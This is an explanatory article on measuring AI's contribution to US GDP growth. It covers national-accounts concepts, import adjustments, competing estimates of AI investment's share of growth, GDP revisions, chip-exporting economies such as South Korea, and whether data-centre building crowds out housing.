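# AI in the growth and inflation data: what investment, token sales, productivity and prices show, and how central banks should treat the evidence

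## How growth is measured and how central banks use the measurements

Artificial intelligence (AI) shows up in economic statistics through investment in data centres, sales of AI services, the amount people produce in an hour, and prices. Governments record most of this in the national accounts, the bookkeeping system used to calculate gross domestic product (GDP), and central banks rely on those accounts when they set interest rates.

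The AI industry's own figures show much faster growth than the national ones. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), up from $1.38 billion a year earlier (Anadolu Ajansı, *Anthropic, üçüncü çeyrekte yaklaşık 17 milyar dolar gelir elde etti*). American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the same quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2026, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*). That is fast, but growth had also been 4% in the second quarter of 2025 before falling to 0.2% in the fourth, according to a chart accompanying Brown (2026), *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. Is AI already changing output and prices, and how should a central bank weigh the evidence?

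### What GDP counts

GDP is the market value of what an economy produces in a given period. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the agency that compiles the American accounts, usually starts from spending:

GDP = C + I + G + X − M

In the equation GDP = C + I + G + (X − M), C is consumer spending, I is private investment, G is government purchases, X is exports and M is imports. Investment here covers buildings, equipment, software and research that firms will use for more than a year, plus changes in their stocks of unsold goods. Buying shares does not count, and neither does a rise in their price, so a higher stock market valuation for an AI company does not by itself add to GDP.

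The GDP formula subtracts imports (M) because C, I, G and X already include them. Retail sales data and most other spending data do not separate domestic goods from foreign ones, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (2025) explains. Each import is added once and subtracted once, so it does not lower GDP.

Statisticians measuring GDP also have to avoid counting the same work twice, which is a problem in an industry with as many layers as AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, a Bank of Italy study by Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), describes the supply chain. American companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom design the specialised chips. Factories in Asia, mainly those of TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea, make most of them, and assemblers in Asia, Mexico and the United States build them into servers. Cloud companies, of which Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the largest,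 put the servers in data centres and rent out computing time. AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic use that time to train and run models, and sell access to the models by subscription or by the token, a unit of text about the size of a word fragment. The final customers are households, firms and governments. Some companies work at several stages of the chain. Google, for example, helps design chips, owns data centres and runs a lab.

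Suppose every link is American, and one year's business looks like this (the numbers are invented):

| Seller | Sale | Price | Inputs used up | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Chips, to the server maker | $60 | $0 | $60 |
| Server maker | A server, to the cloud company | $100 | $60 | $40 |
| Cloud company | Computing time, to the AI lab | $50 | $0 | $50 |
| AI lab | Subscriptions, to households | $80 | $50 | $30 |
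| Total | | $290 | $110 | $180 |

The sales add up to $290, but that total counts the chips twice, once on their own and once as part of the server, and it also counts the computing time twice. Value added, which is a firm's sales minus the inputs it uses up, avoids this double counting and totals $180 across the firms. Final spending is also $180. The server is investment ($100) because the cloud company will use it for years, and the subscriptions are consumption ($80). The chips and the computing time are intermediate sales, so GDP includes them only through the server and the subscriptions.

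If the server maker buys its chips from Taiwan, investment is still $100 and consumption still $80, but imports are $60, so GDP is $120. If the whole server comes from abroad, GDP is $80, which is the value that the cloud company and the lab add at home.

If an accountancy firm rather than a household buys the subscriptions, they too are an intermediate input and enter GDP only through what the firm sells. When a lab rents computing time to train a new model instead of to answer customers' questions, it is doing research and development, which the accounts have treated as investment since 2013. But Carpinelli and colleagues point out that this treatment depends on the company recording the expense as research.

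The Bureau of Economic Analysis' handbook, *Concepts and Methods of the U.S. National Income and Product Accounts* (2019), puts total American sales in 2007, including those between firms, at $26.2 trillion. GDP, which counts only value added, was $14.5 trillion. Adding Nvidia's revenue, Amazon's cloud revenue and Anthropic's revenue also gives a total of sales, so comparing the sum with GDP overstates their contribution to it.

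### Quantities, prices and rates

Nominal, or current-dollar, GDP values output at the prices people paid. Real GDP removes the effect of price changes to measure quantities. Nobody counts the quantities of most items directly, so statisticians divide spending by a price index, called the deflator. In the handbook's example, people buy 10 apples at $0.20 one year and 20 at $0.25 the next. Spending rises 150% because the quantity doubles and the price rises 25% (2 × 1.25 = 2.5).

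With more than one product, measured growth depends on which year's prices are used as weights. The handbook adds oranges to its example, and their price doubles while people buy fewer of them. The quantity of fruit rises 20% at first-year prices but 6% at second-year prices. BEA takes the geometric mean, 12.7%, and links such year-to-year changes into a chain. The choice of weights hardly matters when prices move together, but it matters a lot for computing, where prices move differently.

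Deflators also have to account for changes in quality. When a better computer sells at last year's price, the accounts treat the improvement as a fall in price and a rise in real output. The simplest method tracks the price of an identical product over time, which works well for standardised goods but badly for products that change fast. For the latter, statisticians can use regression to estimate what buyers pay for each characteristic, such as speed or memory, and adjust the price to match. If the deflator misses an improvement, measured real growth is too low and measured inflation too high by the same amount.

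Price indexes also differ in what they cover. The GDP price index covers what a country produces. The index for gross domestic purchases covers what its residents buy, including imports, so higher prices for foreign servers would raise it directly without changing the GDP price index. The index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE) covers only consumers' purchases.

The United States reports quarterly growth at an annual rate, which is how much the economy would grow over a year if the quarter's pace lasted. The formula compounds the quarterly change over four quarters, so a 5% rise in one quarter becomes 21.6%. The 4.3% annual rate for the third quarter of 2026 corresponds to growth of about 1.1% in the quarter itself, which is the kind of figure European statistical offices put in their headlines. Annualising also magnifies one-off events, because it counts a single large delivery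 of servers as if it would recur every quarter.

The accounts then divide the growth rate among its sources. A category's contribution to growth, in percentage points, is roughly its share of GDP times its own growth rate. Consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, so growth of 1.5% there contributes about one point. A category with 2% of GDP must grow by 50% to contribute as much. The published contribution of investment includes imported equipment, which is subtracted on a separate line for imports. The BEA acknowledged in a 2025 note that this makes the sources of growth awkward to read, because inventories can appear to drive GDP in a quarter when all the added goods were imported. The handbook also warns that tables of inflation-adjusted dollars overstate how much products with sharply falling prices, such as computers, matter to growth, and that readers should use the published contributions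 instead.

### Why the figures change

The first, or "advance", estimate of a quarter's GDP comes out about a month after the quarter ends. Most of it is based on two or three months of data from monthly surveys, and past trends and judgement fill the gaps. Second and third estimates follow at monthly intervals. Each September an annual update revises roughly five years of figures, and about every five years a comprehensive update adds the full economic census and new definitions. Updates can change methods as well as data. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) lists a new price index for consumer software among the changes for September 2026, along with data from 2023 tax returns and a fuller business survey.

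*Revisions to Gross Domestic Product, Gross Domestic Income, and Their Major Components* (Fixler, de Francisco and Schaaf, 2024) compares early and latest estimates for 1999 to 2022. The advance estimate of real GDP growth differed from the latest estimate by an average of 1.21 percentage points in either direction. The third estimate differed by 1.19, so two more months of data barely helped. Upward and downward revisions to the advance estimate averaged out to zero, and for current-dollar GDP the advance estimate had the right direction 97% of the time. Early estimates therefore show fairly well whether the economy is growing, but they don't reliably distinguish 2% growth from 3%.

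Early estimates are less reliable for business investment, where an AI boom would first appear. Estimated growth in business structures, which include data-centre buildings, changed by 8.3 percentage points on average between the advance and latest estimates, and the advance figure was typically three points too low. For equipment and intellectual property, which include servers and software, the average change was 4.7 points, with no consistent direction.

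Recent growth estimates have also been revised. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026) cut its estimate for the fourth quarter of 2025 from 1.4% to 0.7% within the normal monthly cycle, and the chart accompanying Brown's article shows 0.2%. Carpinelli and colleagues reported in January 2026 that the economy shrank at a 0.6% rate in the first quarter of 2025. By November, the estimate for that quarter was growth of 0.1%.

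BEA can check GDP against gross domestic income, the sum of wages, profits and other incomes. The two should be equal, since every dollar spent on output is also a dollar of income to somebody, but in practice they differ because they come from different data. BEA also publishes their average. Fixler and colleagues note that nobody can ever observe the "true" value of GDP, so they describe the estimates in terms of reliability rather than accuracy.

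### From output to interest rates

Labour productivity is real output per hour worked. It can rise because workers have more equipment, because they are better qualified, or because firms get more out of the same workers and equipment. Economists measure the first two effects and attribute the rest to total factor productivity (TFP). Suppose output per hour grows 2.5%. Capital per hour grows 3%, and since capital earns about a third of income, it contributes one percentage point. Better qualifications contribute another 0.3 points. TFP growth is the remaining 1.2 points.

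Because TFP is a remainder, it collects every error made elsewhere, including errors in the deflator. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), three Federal Reserve staff members, warn in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* that statisticians may credit AI's gains to capital when they belong to TFP, or the reverse. The distinction matters because a gain from more servers per worker lasts only as long as firms keep replacing the servers, while a better way of working can last after the machines that prompted it are gone.

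Most large central banks target a rate of inflation. The Federal Reserve, which must also pursue maximum employment, aims for 2% a year on the PCE index. Its main tool is a short-term interest rate, which influences how much households and firms borrow and spend. Because prices respond with a delay, the Fed has to act on the inflation it expects, and it uses three further concepts to judge what that will be.

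Potential output is what the economy can produce without pushing inflation up. It grows with the number of hours people work and with the trend in productivity. The output gap is the percentage difference between actual and potential output. When actual output exceeds potential, firms compete for scarce workers and materials, and wages and prices tend to rise faster. When it is below potential, inflation tends to fall. The neutral rate, or r*, is the inflation-adjusted interest rate that neither stimulates nor restrains spending. If the neutral rate were 1% and people expected inflation of 2%, a policy rate of 3% would be neutral, 4% would slow the economy and 2% would speed it up. When inflation is above target or the output gap is positive, a central bank generally wants its policy rate above neutral.

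In this framework, the effect of faster growth on interest rates depends on its cause. If firms are spending heavily on data centres while the economy's capacity is unchanged, the output gap opens and the case for higher rates gets stronger. If AI is letting people produce more per hour, potential output rises alongside actual output and the gap may not open at all. Quarterly GDP growth could be the same in both cases. Faster expected growth may also raise the neutral rate, so the second case could call for higher rates even without a gap.

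Statisticians cannot measure any of the three concepts directly. Potential output is the level of output that would have kept inflation steady, and economists estimate it by smoothing past output or by combining trend estimates of hours, capital and TFP. Both methods are least reliable for the most recent quarters, because economists need later data to tell a change in trend from a temporary movement. The estimated output gap is uncertain for the same reason, and also because GDP is revised. A revision of 1.2 points to one quarter's annualised growth changes the level of output by about 0.3%, and changes the estimated gap by a similar amount unless the estimate of potential output changes too.

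Economists infer the neutral rate from how the economy behaves. If the real interest rate has been near 1% for some time, output is close to potential and inflation is steady, the neutral rate is probably near 1%. To make that inference, they need an estimate of potential output, which depends on an estimate of trend productivity, and a new trend in productivity usually takes years to show up clearly.

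## Counting AI investment in GDP

Companies have to build and equip data centres before they can sell much from them, so AI appears in GDP first as investment. Carpinelli and colleagues report that eight large American technology companies made capital expenditures of $245 billion in 2024 and more than $275 billion in the first three quarters of 2025. The largest companies are expected to spend roughly $700 billion in 2026, according to Gizmodo's *AI Added ‘Basically Zero’ to US Economic Growth Last Year*. If the 2025 total came to about $400 billion, the increase is around $300 billion, or 1% of American GDP, which is a little over $30 trillion.

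That rough calculation does not mean that AI investment adds a percentage point to growth. Some of the money buys land, which adds nothing to GDP because nobody produced it. Some pays for data centres in other countries. Microsoft said that more than half of the $80 billion it planned to spend in its 2025 financial year would be in the United States, with the rest abroad. Some has nothing to do with AI. Amazon is consistently the largest spender, but Soto and colleagues note that servers and networking gear made up only about a third of its property and equipment at the end of 2025, because it also owns warehouses. Company totals can also be too low, since a cloud company that leases a data centre may not record the cost of building it.

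Economists work from the BEA's investment data, which cover spending inside the United States. The data have no separate line for AI, so each estimate depends on what the economist includes and subtracts.

### Building an estimate

Computers and peripheral equipment, the obvious category to start with, includes servers but also ordinary office computers. Software investment is about three times as large, and most of it predates the AI boom. Data-centre construction is the category least mixed with unrelated spending, but it is small because most of the cost of a data centre is the equipment inside it. Power facilities serve data centres, factories and everyone else on the grid. Soto and colleagues leave out communication equipment because it includes mobile phones and broadcast transmitters as well as the networking gear that links servers. Their estimate covers computers, software, data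 centres and power.

Each category's contribution to GDP growth is roughly its share of GDP times its own growth rate. Soto and colleagues use the previous quarter's share and multiply the category's real growth in the current quarter by four. They add a small correction because headline growth compounds over the four quarters. When GDP is growing at 2.1%, the correction for a category that makes up 5% of GDP is about a thousandth of a percentage point.

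Imports then have to be subtracted from investment, but the accounts' trade line for computers, peripherals and parts mixes servers for data centres with laptops for households. Soto and colleagues scale it down by the share of capital goods in all imports of capital and consumer goods, leaving out food and cars. If that share were 60%, they would subtract 60% of computer imports from investment. They scale exports the same way. This method probably reduces computer imports too much at the moment. Servers account for much of the recent growth in these imports (Carpinelli and colleagues find that server imports nearly doubled in the first three quarters of 2025 from a year earlier), so businesses probably bought a larger share of the added computers than the average for all goods implies.

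Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* gives the resulting figures for the first quarter of 2026, when the official growth estimate was 2.1%. The shares and the contribution before imports are calculated from these figures.

| First quarter of 2026 | Points of annualised growth | Share of 2.1% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, data centres, power and computers | 1.18 | 56% |
| Net imports of computers, peripherals and parts | −0.45 | |
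| Contribution after imports | 0.73 | 35% |

This estimate counts all the growth in the chosen categories as AI. Firms were buying more software every year before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and some of that growth would have continued. If 0.3 of the 1.18 points were ordinary growth (an invented figure), AI's contribution after imports would fall to 0.43 points, a fifth of growth instead of a third. Economists can estimate the ordinary part by extending the pre-2023 trend and treating anything above it as AI. Soto and colleagues warn that this gets less reliable every year, because other things also change the trend. The method also can't show whether AI projects took money and workers away from other investment, which is part of working out how the economy would have done without AI.

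The same method gives a very different answer one quarter earlier. In the fourth quarter of 2025, spending in the four categories contributed 0.75 percentage points to GDP growth and net imports subtracted 0.61, leaving 0.14. The BEA's estimate of GDP growth for that quarter was 0.5% from April 2026 until the September update. On that estimate, AI investment was 150% of growth before subtracting net imports and 28% after.

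### What the import adjustment means

Axios and Soto and colleagues both call imports a drag on growth, a common phrase that is easy to misread. The accounts add each import once and subtract it once, so GDP is the same whether or not a cloud company buys a server from Taiwan. The subtraction removes the foreign production included in the investment figure and does not measure any harm from the import.

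So banning foreign servers would not have added the 0.45 points in the table to US growth, because it would have removed the investment as well. Imports can reduce domestic output when a buyer chooses a foreign product over an American one, but the accounts do not show what the buyer would otherwise have done. American alternatives for AI chips are still limited, although some US plants have begun production with public subsidies.

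Michael Waugh, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that AI-related products made up 23% of American imports in 2025, up from 15% in 2023. Computer hardware was about half of that, and the rest included electrical equipment, networking gear and cooling systems. Bove (2026), in *The AI boom is single-handedly carrying the U.S. import market*, reports that these imports had grown 73% since 2023, against 3% for all other products. By January 2026, non-AI imports were 14% below their typical 2023 level. Tariffs explain some of the difference. At the end of 2025, the average rate paid was 4.5% on AI-related products and 12.1% on other goods, because about 69% of AI-related imports were on at least one exemption list.

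Waugh calculates that the American goods deficit of $1.2 trillion in 2025 would have been about $194 billion smaller if AI trade had grown only as fast as other trade since 2023. Bove's figures of $265 billion for AI imports and $71 billion for AI exports are probably the amounts by which each exceeded that slower path, since they differ by exactly $194 billion. They cannot be the full totals, because goods imports must be larger than the $1.2 trillion deficit, so AI's 23% share of them must be more than $276 billion.

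Subtracting imports is simple in principle, but three problems make it imprecise.

Timing can distort estimates of AI's contribution to GDP. Suppose a server is imported in March and installed in a data centre in June. The import and the addition to inventories count in the first quarter, and the fixed investment counts in the second. GDP is right in both quarters, but an AI estimate that subtracts the import and leaves out inventories will be too low in the first and too high in the second. In the first quarter of 2025, computer imports grew at an annual rate of 236% and investment in computers at 104%, according to Carpinelli and colleagues. Importers were rushing to get ahead of tariffs, and some of the equipment probably went into storage. If so, AI's net contribution in that quarter was larger than the usual calculation gives.

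Prices cause a different error. In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, James Knightley of the Dutch bank ING notes that chip prices have risen steeply because demand is strong and supply is limited. He therefore divides the value of tech imports by a producer price index for electronic components before subtracting them. This is reasonable because real GDP measures quantities, but the result is reliable only if the price indexes for investment and imports move together. Suppose firms import the same number of servers as last quarter at a 20% higher price. If the import index records the whole increase and the investment index records none, real investment rises 20%, real imports stay flat, and GDP appears to grow although US production has not changed.

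The last problem is how the accounts record profit from chip design. If an imported server costs $100, of which $50 is Nvidia's profit for designing the chips, the accounts should record $100 of imports and $50 of exports, because Americans produced the design. If the exports go unrecorded or the profit appears in a foreign subsidiary, measured American GDP is $50 too low. Carpinelli and colleagues list this among the reasons why official statistics may understate AI's contribution. They also mention that some servers may be classed as inputs used up in production, which would remove them from the investment data.

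### Why the estimates disagree

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, made the best-known estimate. Investment in information processing equipment and software is about 4% of GDP, and Furman calculated that it accounted for 92% of American growth in the first half of 2025. On the data of the time, GDP had shrunk at a 0.6% rate in the first quarter and grown at 3.8% in the second, an average of 1.6%. So 92% is about 1.5 points, leaving 0.1 for the rest of the economy. Furman did not subtract imports. The figure also depends on a growth rate that the BEA has since changed: with revised growth of 0.1% and 4% in those quarters, the same 1.5 points would be about 70% of the total. (That is approximate, since the investment figures may have changed too.)

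Other estimates that did not adjust for imports were lower but still large. The investment bank J.P. Morgan estimated that AI-related capital spending contributed 1.1 percentage points to growth, more than consumer spending did, and the research firm Evercore ISI put the contribution at 70% of growth in the first half of 2025.

*Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026), written for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, covers a wider set of categories, including research and development, and compares the boom with the dot-com years of the late 1990s. Gizmodo gives its result as 39% of growth in the third quarter of 2025, which is hard to believe for that quarter alone. Growth was estimated at the time to be 4.4%, so 39% would be 1.7 points. But business equipment of every kind contributed only 0.28 points, according to BEA's *Contributions to Percent Change in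 Real Gross Domestic Product* (2026), and software investment grew just 3.1%, which adds less than 0.1 points. The percentage makes more sense for the first three quarters together, when growth averaged about 2.5%, because 39% would then be about one point, close to J.P. Morgan's figure.

Carpinelli and colleagues find that investment in information processing equipment and software contributed more than one percentage point to growth in the first quarter of 2025, but about 0.3 points after they subtract imported computers. The net contributions in the next two quarters were 0.6 and 0.2 points. They estimate that this net investment accounted for around 20% of growth on average over the nine months, though their rounded figures give a share closer to 15%. Consumer spending contributed 0.4, 1.7 and 2.4 points in the same quarters, so AI investment was not what kept the economy growing.

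They also took a different approach, summing the value added of the industries that make electronics, process data and design computer systems. This needs no import adjustment because value added already excludes purchased inputs. The three industries contributed 0.48 points in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.69 in the second, about 40% of growth in that half-year. More than half of the second-quarter figure (0.38 points) came from computer systems design, which includes a lot of ordinary IT consulting. The 40% therefore measures the technology sector's contribution, including the services it sells as well as the equipment it installs, and can't be compared directly with an estimate of AI investment.

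At the other extreme, Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, said that AI investment had contributed "basically zero" to American growth in 2025, because so much of the equipment is imported. This is not far from the Bank of Italy and Federal Reserve estimates, whose net figures for the four quarters of 2025 are 0.3, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.14 percentage points, an average of 0.3. That difference is small compared with the normal revision to a quarter's GDP growth.

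Knightley's article is the most useful for seeing where the differences come from, because it applies several methods to the same data. Over the year to the second quarter of 2026:

- All information processing equipment, software and data centres accounted for 50.2% of growth. Knightley thinks this is too broad, since it takes in medical instruments and photocopiers.
- Computers, peripherals and software alone accounted for 44%.
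- Subtracting net imports of computers, peripherals and semiconductors reduced that to 36%.
- Some of what remained was ordinary technology spending, so Knightley settled on "around a third".

Growth over that year was about 2.1% on the estimates available in August, so the range runs from roughly 0.7 to 1.1 points.

The main estimates compare as follows.

| Estimate | Period | What it counts | Imports subtracted? | Share of growth |
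|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furman | First half of 2025 | Information processing equipment, software | No | 92% |
| Evercore ISI | First half of 2025 | AI-driven investment | No | 70% |
| Rubinton and Patro | Probably first three quarters of 2025 | Hardware, software, R&D, data centres | No | 39% |
| Carpinelli and colleagues, by spending | First three quarters of 2025 | Information processing equipment, software | Yes | About 20% |
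| Carpinelli and colleagues, by value added | First half of 2025 | Output of technology industries | Not needed | About 40% |
| Hatzius | 2025 | AI investment | Yes | "Basically zero" |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | Computers, software, data centres, power | Yes | 35% |
| Knightley | Year to second quarter of 2026 | Several sets of categories | Both ways | 36% to 50% |

Subtracting imports makes the biggest difference to the 2025 estimates. For the first half of that year, Carpinelli and colleagues' net figures put AI investment at 28% of growth, compared with Evercore's 70% without the adjustment. In Knightley's data for 2026, subtracting imports lowers the share by only eight percentage points, partly because adjusting for fast-rising chip prices makes the increase in imports look smaller. The choice of categories matters less, but the difference between Furman and Evercore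 shows that it can still change the estimate by 20 percentage points.

The rest of the disagreement comes from expressing the result as a share of growth. When the economy barely grows, a category that expands can account for most of the total, or more than all of it if other categories shrink. Furman's 92% therefore reflects a weak half-year as much as an investment boom. Contributions in percentage points avoid this problem. After subtracting imports, the estimates for the five quarters from the start of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026 average about 0.4 percentage points, while growth averaged about 2%. This average combines two teams' methods and uses the GDP figures available at the time. A fair estimate for that period is therefore about a fifth of growth, although Knightley's method would give more, and allowing for what firms would have bought anyway would give less.

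Central banks can still use the figure before imports are subtracted, since it shows how much firms want to spend and borrow. But assembling a server in Mexico does not take up American factory labor, so the figure net of imports is the better guide to pressure on the economy's capacity.

### Growth in 2026

The BEA has revised its growth estimates for recent quarters several times. The table combines the history in BEA's *GDP Price Index* (2026) with the later figures for the fourth quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. All growth rates are annualised.

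| Quarter | First estimate | Second | Third | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter 2025 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| First quarter 2026 | 2.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| Second quarter 2026 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Third quarter 2026 | 3.4% | 4.3% | – | 4.3% |

These changes also affect AI's share of growth. Soto and colleagues estimated AI's contribution in the first quarter of 2026 at 0.73 points, which was 35% of that quarter's growth as reported in July. It would be 29% of the latest growth figure if the investment data had not changed as well.

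BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) attributed growth to investment, consumer spending and government spending. Exports fell, and imports rose by more than in the second quarter. Investment rose mainly in equipment and private inventories, with wholesalers and manufacturers adding most to their stocks. This pattern is expected when firms import equipment faster than they install it, but the inventory figures cover every kind of product.

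On 25 November the Bureau of Economic Analysis raised its growth estimate by 0.9 points to 4.3%, mainly because of investment and consumer spending. Brown attributed the stronger investment to the AI buildout and software. Software accounted for much of the change in investment, mainly because the BEA had received revised producer prices, which it uses to convert software spending into real quantities, according to IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026). That part of the revision therefore means that each dollar bought more software than the BEA first thought, not that firms spent more. The BEA also raised its estimate of current-dollar GDP growth by 0.6 points, from 5.6% to 6.2%, which leaves about 0.3 points of the 0.9 to lower measured inflation.

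The figure that attracted the most attention was real final sales to private domestic purchasers, which rose at a 5.8% rate. It adds consumer spending and private fixed investment. Economists often prefer it to GDP as a guide to underlying demand because it leaves out trade, inventories and government spending, which fluctuate from quarter to quarter. But because it leaves out trade, it doesn't subtract imports, so in an AI boom every foreign server that a cloud company installs counts in full. The 5.8% is a good measure of how fast private spending is growing but overstates growth in US production.

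In the first estimate, final sales grew 4.9%. They make up about 85% of GDP, so they contributed a little over four percentage points to growth. GDP grew 3.4%, which means government, inventories and trade together must have subtracted about 0.8 points. Since government and inventories both added to growth, trade subtracted more than that.

Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy races ahead with 3.4% growth in third quarter*, reports that business investment grew at a rate of nearly 13% in the same estimate, with computers and related technology leading the increase in equipment. Business investment is about 14% of GDP, so it added around 1.8 percentage points to growth before subtracting imports. That is a rough ceiling for AI's gross contribution in the quarter, unless other business investment shrank, and AI's net contribution will have been well below it.

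Gross domestic income, which measures the economy's output by the income it generates, grew 4.4%, which supports the faster growth figure. But the pace may not last. Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, cites forecasts made on 25 November from early data that showed 2.9% fourth-quarter growth in both GDP and private final sales.

### The economies that sell the equipment

The imports subtracted in calculating American GDP count towards the GDP of the countries that produce them. Much of the spending "adds to Taiwanese GDP, and it adds to Korean GDP", as Hatzius said. The clearest case is South Korea, where Samsung and SK Hynix make roughly 70% of the world's DRAM, the standard kind of computer memory, and most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

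South Korean GDP grew 1.8% in the first quarter of 2026, 0.6% in the second and 1.1% in the third, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's Q3 real GDP growth revised up* (2026). These rates are not annualized. The third-quarter figure equals an annual rate of about 4.5%, slightly above the American rate. The central bank had originally forecast growth of 0.3% for the quarter. Exports rose 2.9% with strong shipments of semiconductors, and investment in machinery rose 4.6% as firms bought equipment for making chips, while household spending fell 0.2%. South Korea's investment figure also needs an adjustment for imports, because its chipmakers buy some of their machines abroad. Imports rose 3.2%, partly because of these machines and partly because of crude oil.

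The real growth figures understate how much South Korea has gained. In current prices, its GDP was 29.7% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, the fastest increase since 1979. The GDP deflator, which measures the prices of everything the country produces, rose 25.3%, leaving real growth of about 3.5%. Because households are cutting back, such a large rise in the deflator most likely comes from higher export prices, and memory chips are the most plausible source. Soto and colleagues use Korean export prices for DRAM and other semiconductors as a gauge of AI's input costs.

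Real GDP rises when a country exports more chips, but not when foreigners pay more for the same chips. Real national income also reflects what the export earnings can buy, and it grew 3.8% in the third quarter, more than three times as fast as real GDP. For the American buyers of these chips, higher prices mean that the same $100 billion of capital spending buys fewer servers.

Taiwan and Mexico together supplied about half of American imports of AI-related products in 2025. Mexico sells servers, as well as wiring and cooling equipment for data centers. Carpinelli and colleagues report that Mexico's exports of AI-related products now rival its exports of car parts, traditionally one of its main industries. Vietnam has also become a large source of servers.

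Export totals exaggerate the gain to countries that do the assembly. For example, if a Mexican factory imports $80 of chips and parts and ships a $100 server to Texas, it adds $20 to Mexican GDP. The United States subtracts the full $100 as an import from Mexico, even though most of the server's value came from Taiwan, South Korea and chip design in the United States itself.

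## Separating AI from the ordinary business cycle

AI's contribution to growth is its share of growth that has already happened, while its effect is the difference between actual growth and what growth would have been without the AI boom. Suppose a contractor builds a $100 million data centre with a crew that would otherwise have built $60 million of houses. The data centre contributes $100 million to GDP, but its effect is $40 million. If the boom also raises share prices, leading shareholders to spend another $10 million, the total effect is $50 million.

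The comparison also depends on what the Federal Reserve would have done. Suppose AI spending adds 0.4 percentage points to demand. If the Fed holds its interest rate steady and the economy has idle workers, most of that demand can become extra output. If the economy is already at capacity and the Fed keeps rates higher to hold total spending down, other borrowers cut back. AI's effect on GDP could then be close to zero, even though its measured contribution would still be 0.4 points.

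### Crowding out

Housing is the obvious place to look for crowding out, because buyers rely on credit and builders hire the same electricians, plumbers and cooling specialists as data centres. Housing investment fell at an annual rate of 3.3% in the third quarter of 2026, its sixth fall in seven quarters, according to the first estimate (Wiseman, 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). *Residential Investment Nowcasted Down* (Chinn, 2026) cites a model-based forecast of a 7.9% fall in the fourth quarter, which would take 0.29 percentage points off GDP growth.

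Those two forecast figures imply that housing investment is about 3.7% of GDP, so the third-quarter fall subtracted about 0.12 points from growth. If data centres caused a third of both falls (a share assumed for illustration), they reduced growth by 0.04 points in the third quarter and 0.1 in the fourth. AI investment net of imports has contributed about 0.4 points on average. Crowding out in housing would offset most of that only if housing would otherwise have grown strongly.

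The best evidence for crowding out comes from the labour market. Housing contractors cut 27,800 jobs in the year to November 2026, while contractors working on data centres, factories and offices added 80,600 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Millennials waiting on starter homes got more bad news Friday*). The accounting firm KPMG found that weekly pay for electricians, plumbers and cooling specialists in the 12 states with the most data-centre construction rose nearly 7% a year between early 2024 and early 2026, against about 4% for all industries nationwide. In September 47% of home builders reported labour shortages, up from 42% in April 2025 and more than at any time in the building boom of 2004 to 2006.

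Even if everyone who left residential contracting moved to non-residential contracting, they would fill only about a third of the new jobs there. The pay figures are harder to interpret. In the first quarter of 2026, pay rose 6.7% at electrical contractors that work on non-residential buildings but 2.6% at those that work on homes. If home builders had plenty of buyers but too few electricians, they would probably raise pay to keep the electricians they had. Falling employment with slow pay growth looks more like weak demand for houses.

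Slow pay growth does not, however, rule out a shortage of workers. In KPMG's study of an earlier labour shortage, immigration enforcement reduced the construction workforce in some American counties between 2008 and 2013. Builders there put up fewer homes, and the price of a new home of given quality rose 12% to 17% within three years, but construction wages did not rise.

The timing of the housing slump does not fit well with the idea that AI investment crowded out housing. In the third quarter of 2025, housing investment was 15.3% below its 2021 peak and 3.5% below a smaller peak in early 2024, according to Angry Bear's *Strong Q3 GDP, but long leading components are mixed* (2025). These figures imply that it was already about 12% below the 2021 peak in early 2024, before the largest increases in AI spending.

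The pattern of building doesn't fit well either. The National Association of Home Builders' *Large Metro Core Counties Drive Drop in Single-Family Market Share* (2026) attributes weak construction of single-family houses in the second quarter of 2026 to material costs, interest rates and uncertainty. The weakness covered most kinds of area, not just data-centre hubs, and construction of apartment buildings, which also need electricians, grew in most regions. Ken Simonson, chief economist of a trade association for contractors, told Osmonbekov that high mortgage rates and high house prices relative to income explain most of the decline.

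Weak home building may also make data centres easier to build. Oxford Economics, a consultancy, lists the soft housing market among the reasons the shortage of skilled workers has eased. Data-centre developers can hire electricians more easily when there are fewer houses to wire. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that data centres squeezed out home building in the third quarter, but the article's only evidence is that one rose while the other fell.

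Credit could be a stronger link than labour, because it affects home buyers everywhere. The economist Neil Dutta told Fortune (2025) that when technology companies announce more investment, their share prices rise, financial conditions loosen, and the Fed keeps interest rates higher than it otherwise would. In Senate testimony, West (2026) argued that AI companies' growing use of credit may pull capital away from manufacturing and small businesses. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft reported a combined $130.65 billion of capital spending in the first quarter of 2026.

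Nobody has measured how much of the current mortgage rate comes from AI. Brown reports that consumer prices in October were 3.8% higher than a year earlier, so mortgage rates would probably be high even without AI. The United States also borrows from abroad to pay for imports, which include much of the AI equipment. Servers built in Taiwan with foreign savings take little money or labor away from American home building.

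Competition for electricity is the weakest case for attributing price rises to AI. University of Florida figures show that the average residential electricity price rose 32% between 2020 and 2025, but the largest annual increase came between 2021 and 2022, before the AI boom began.

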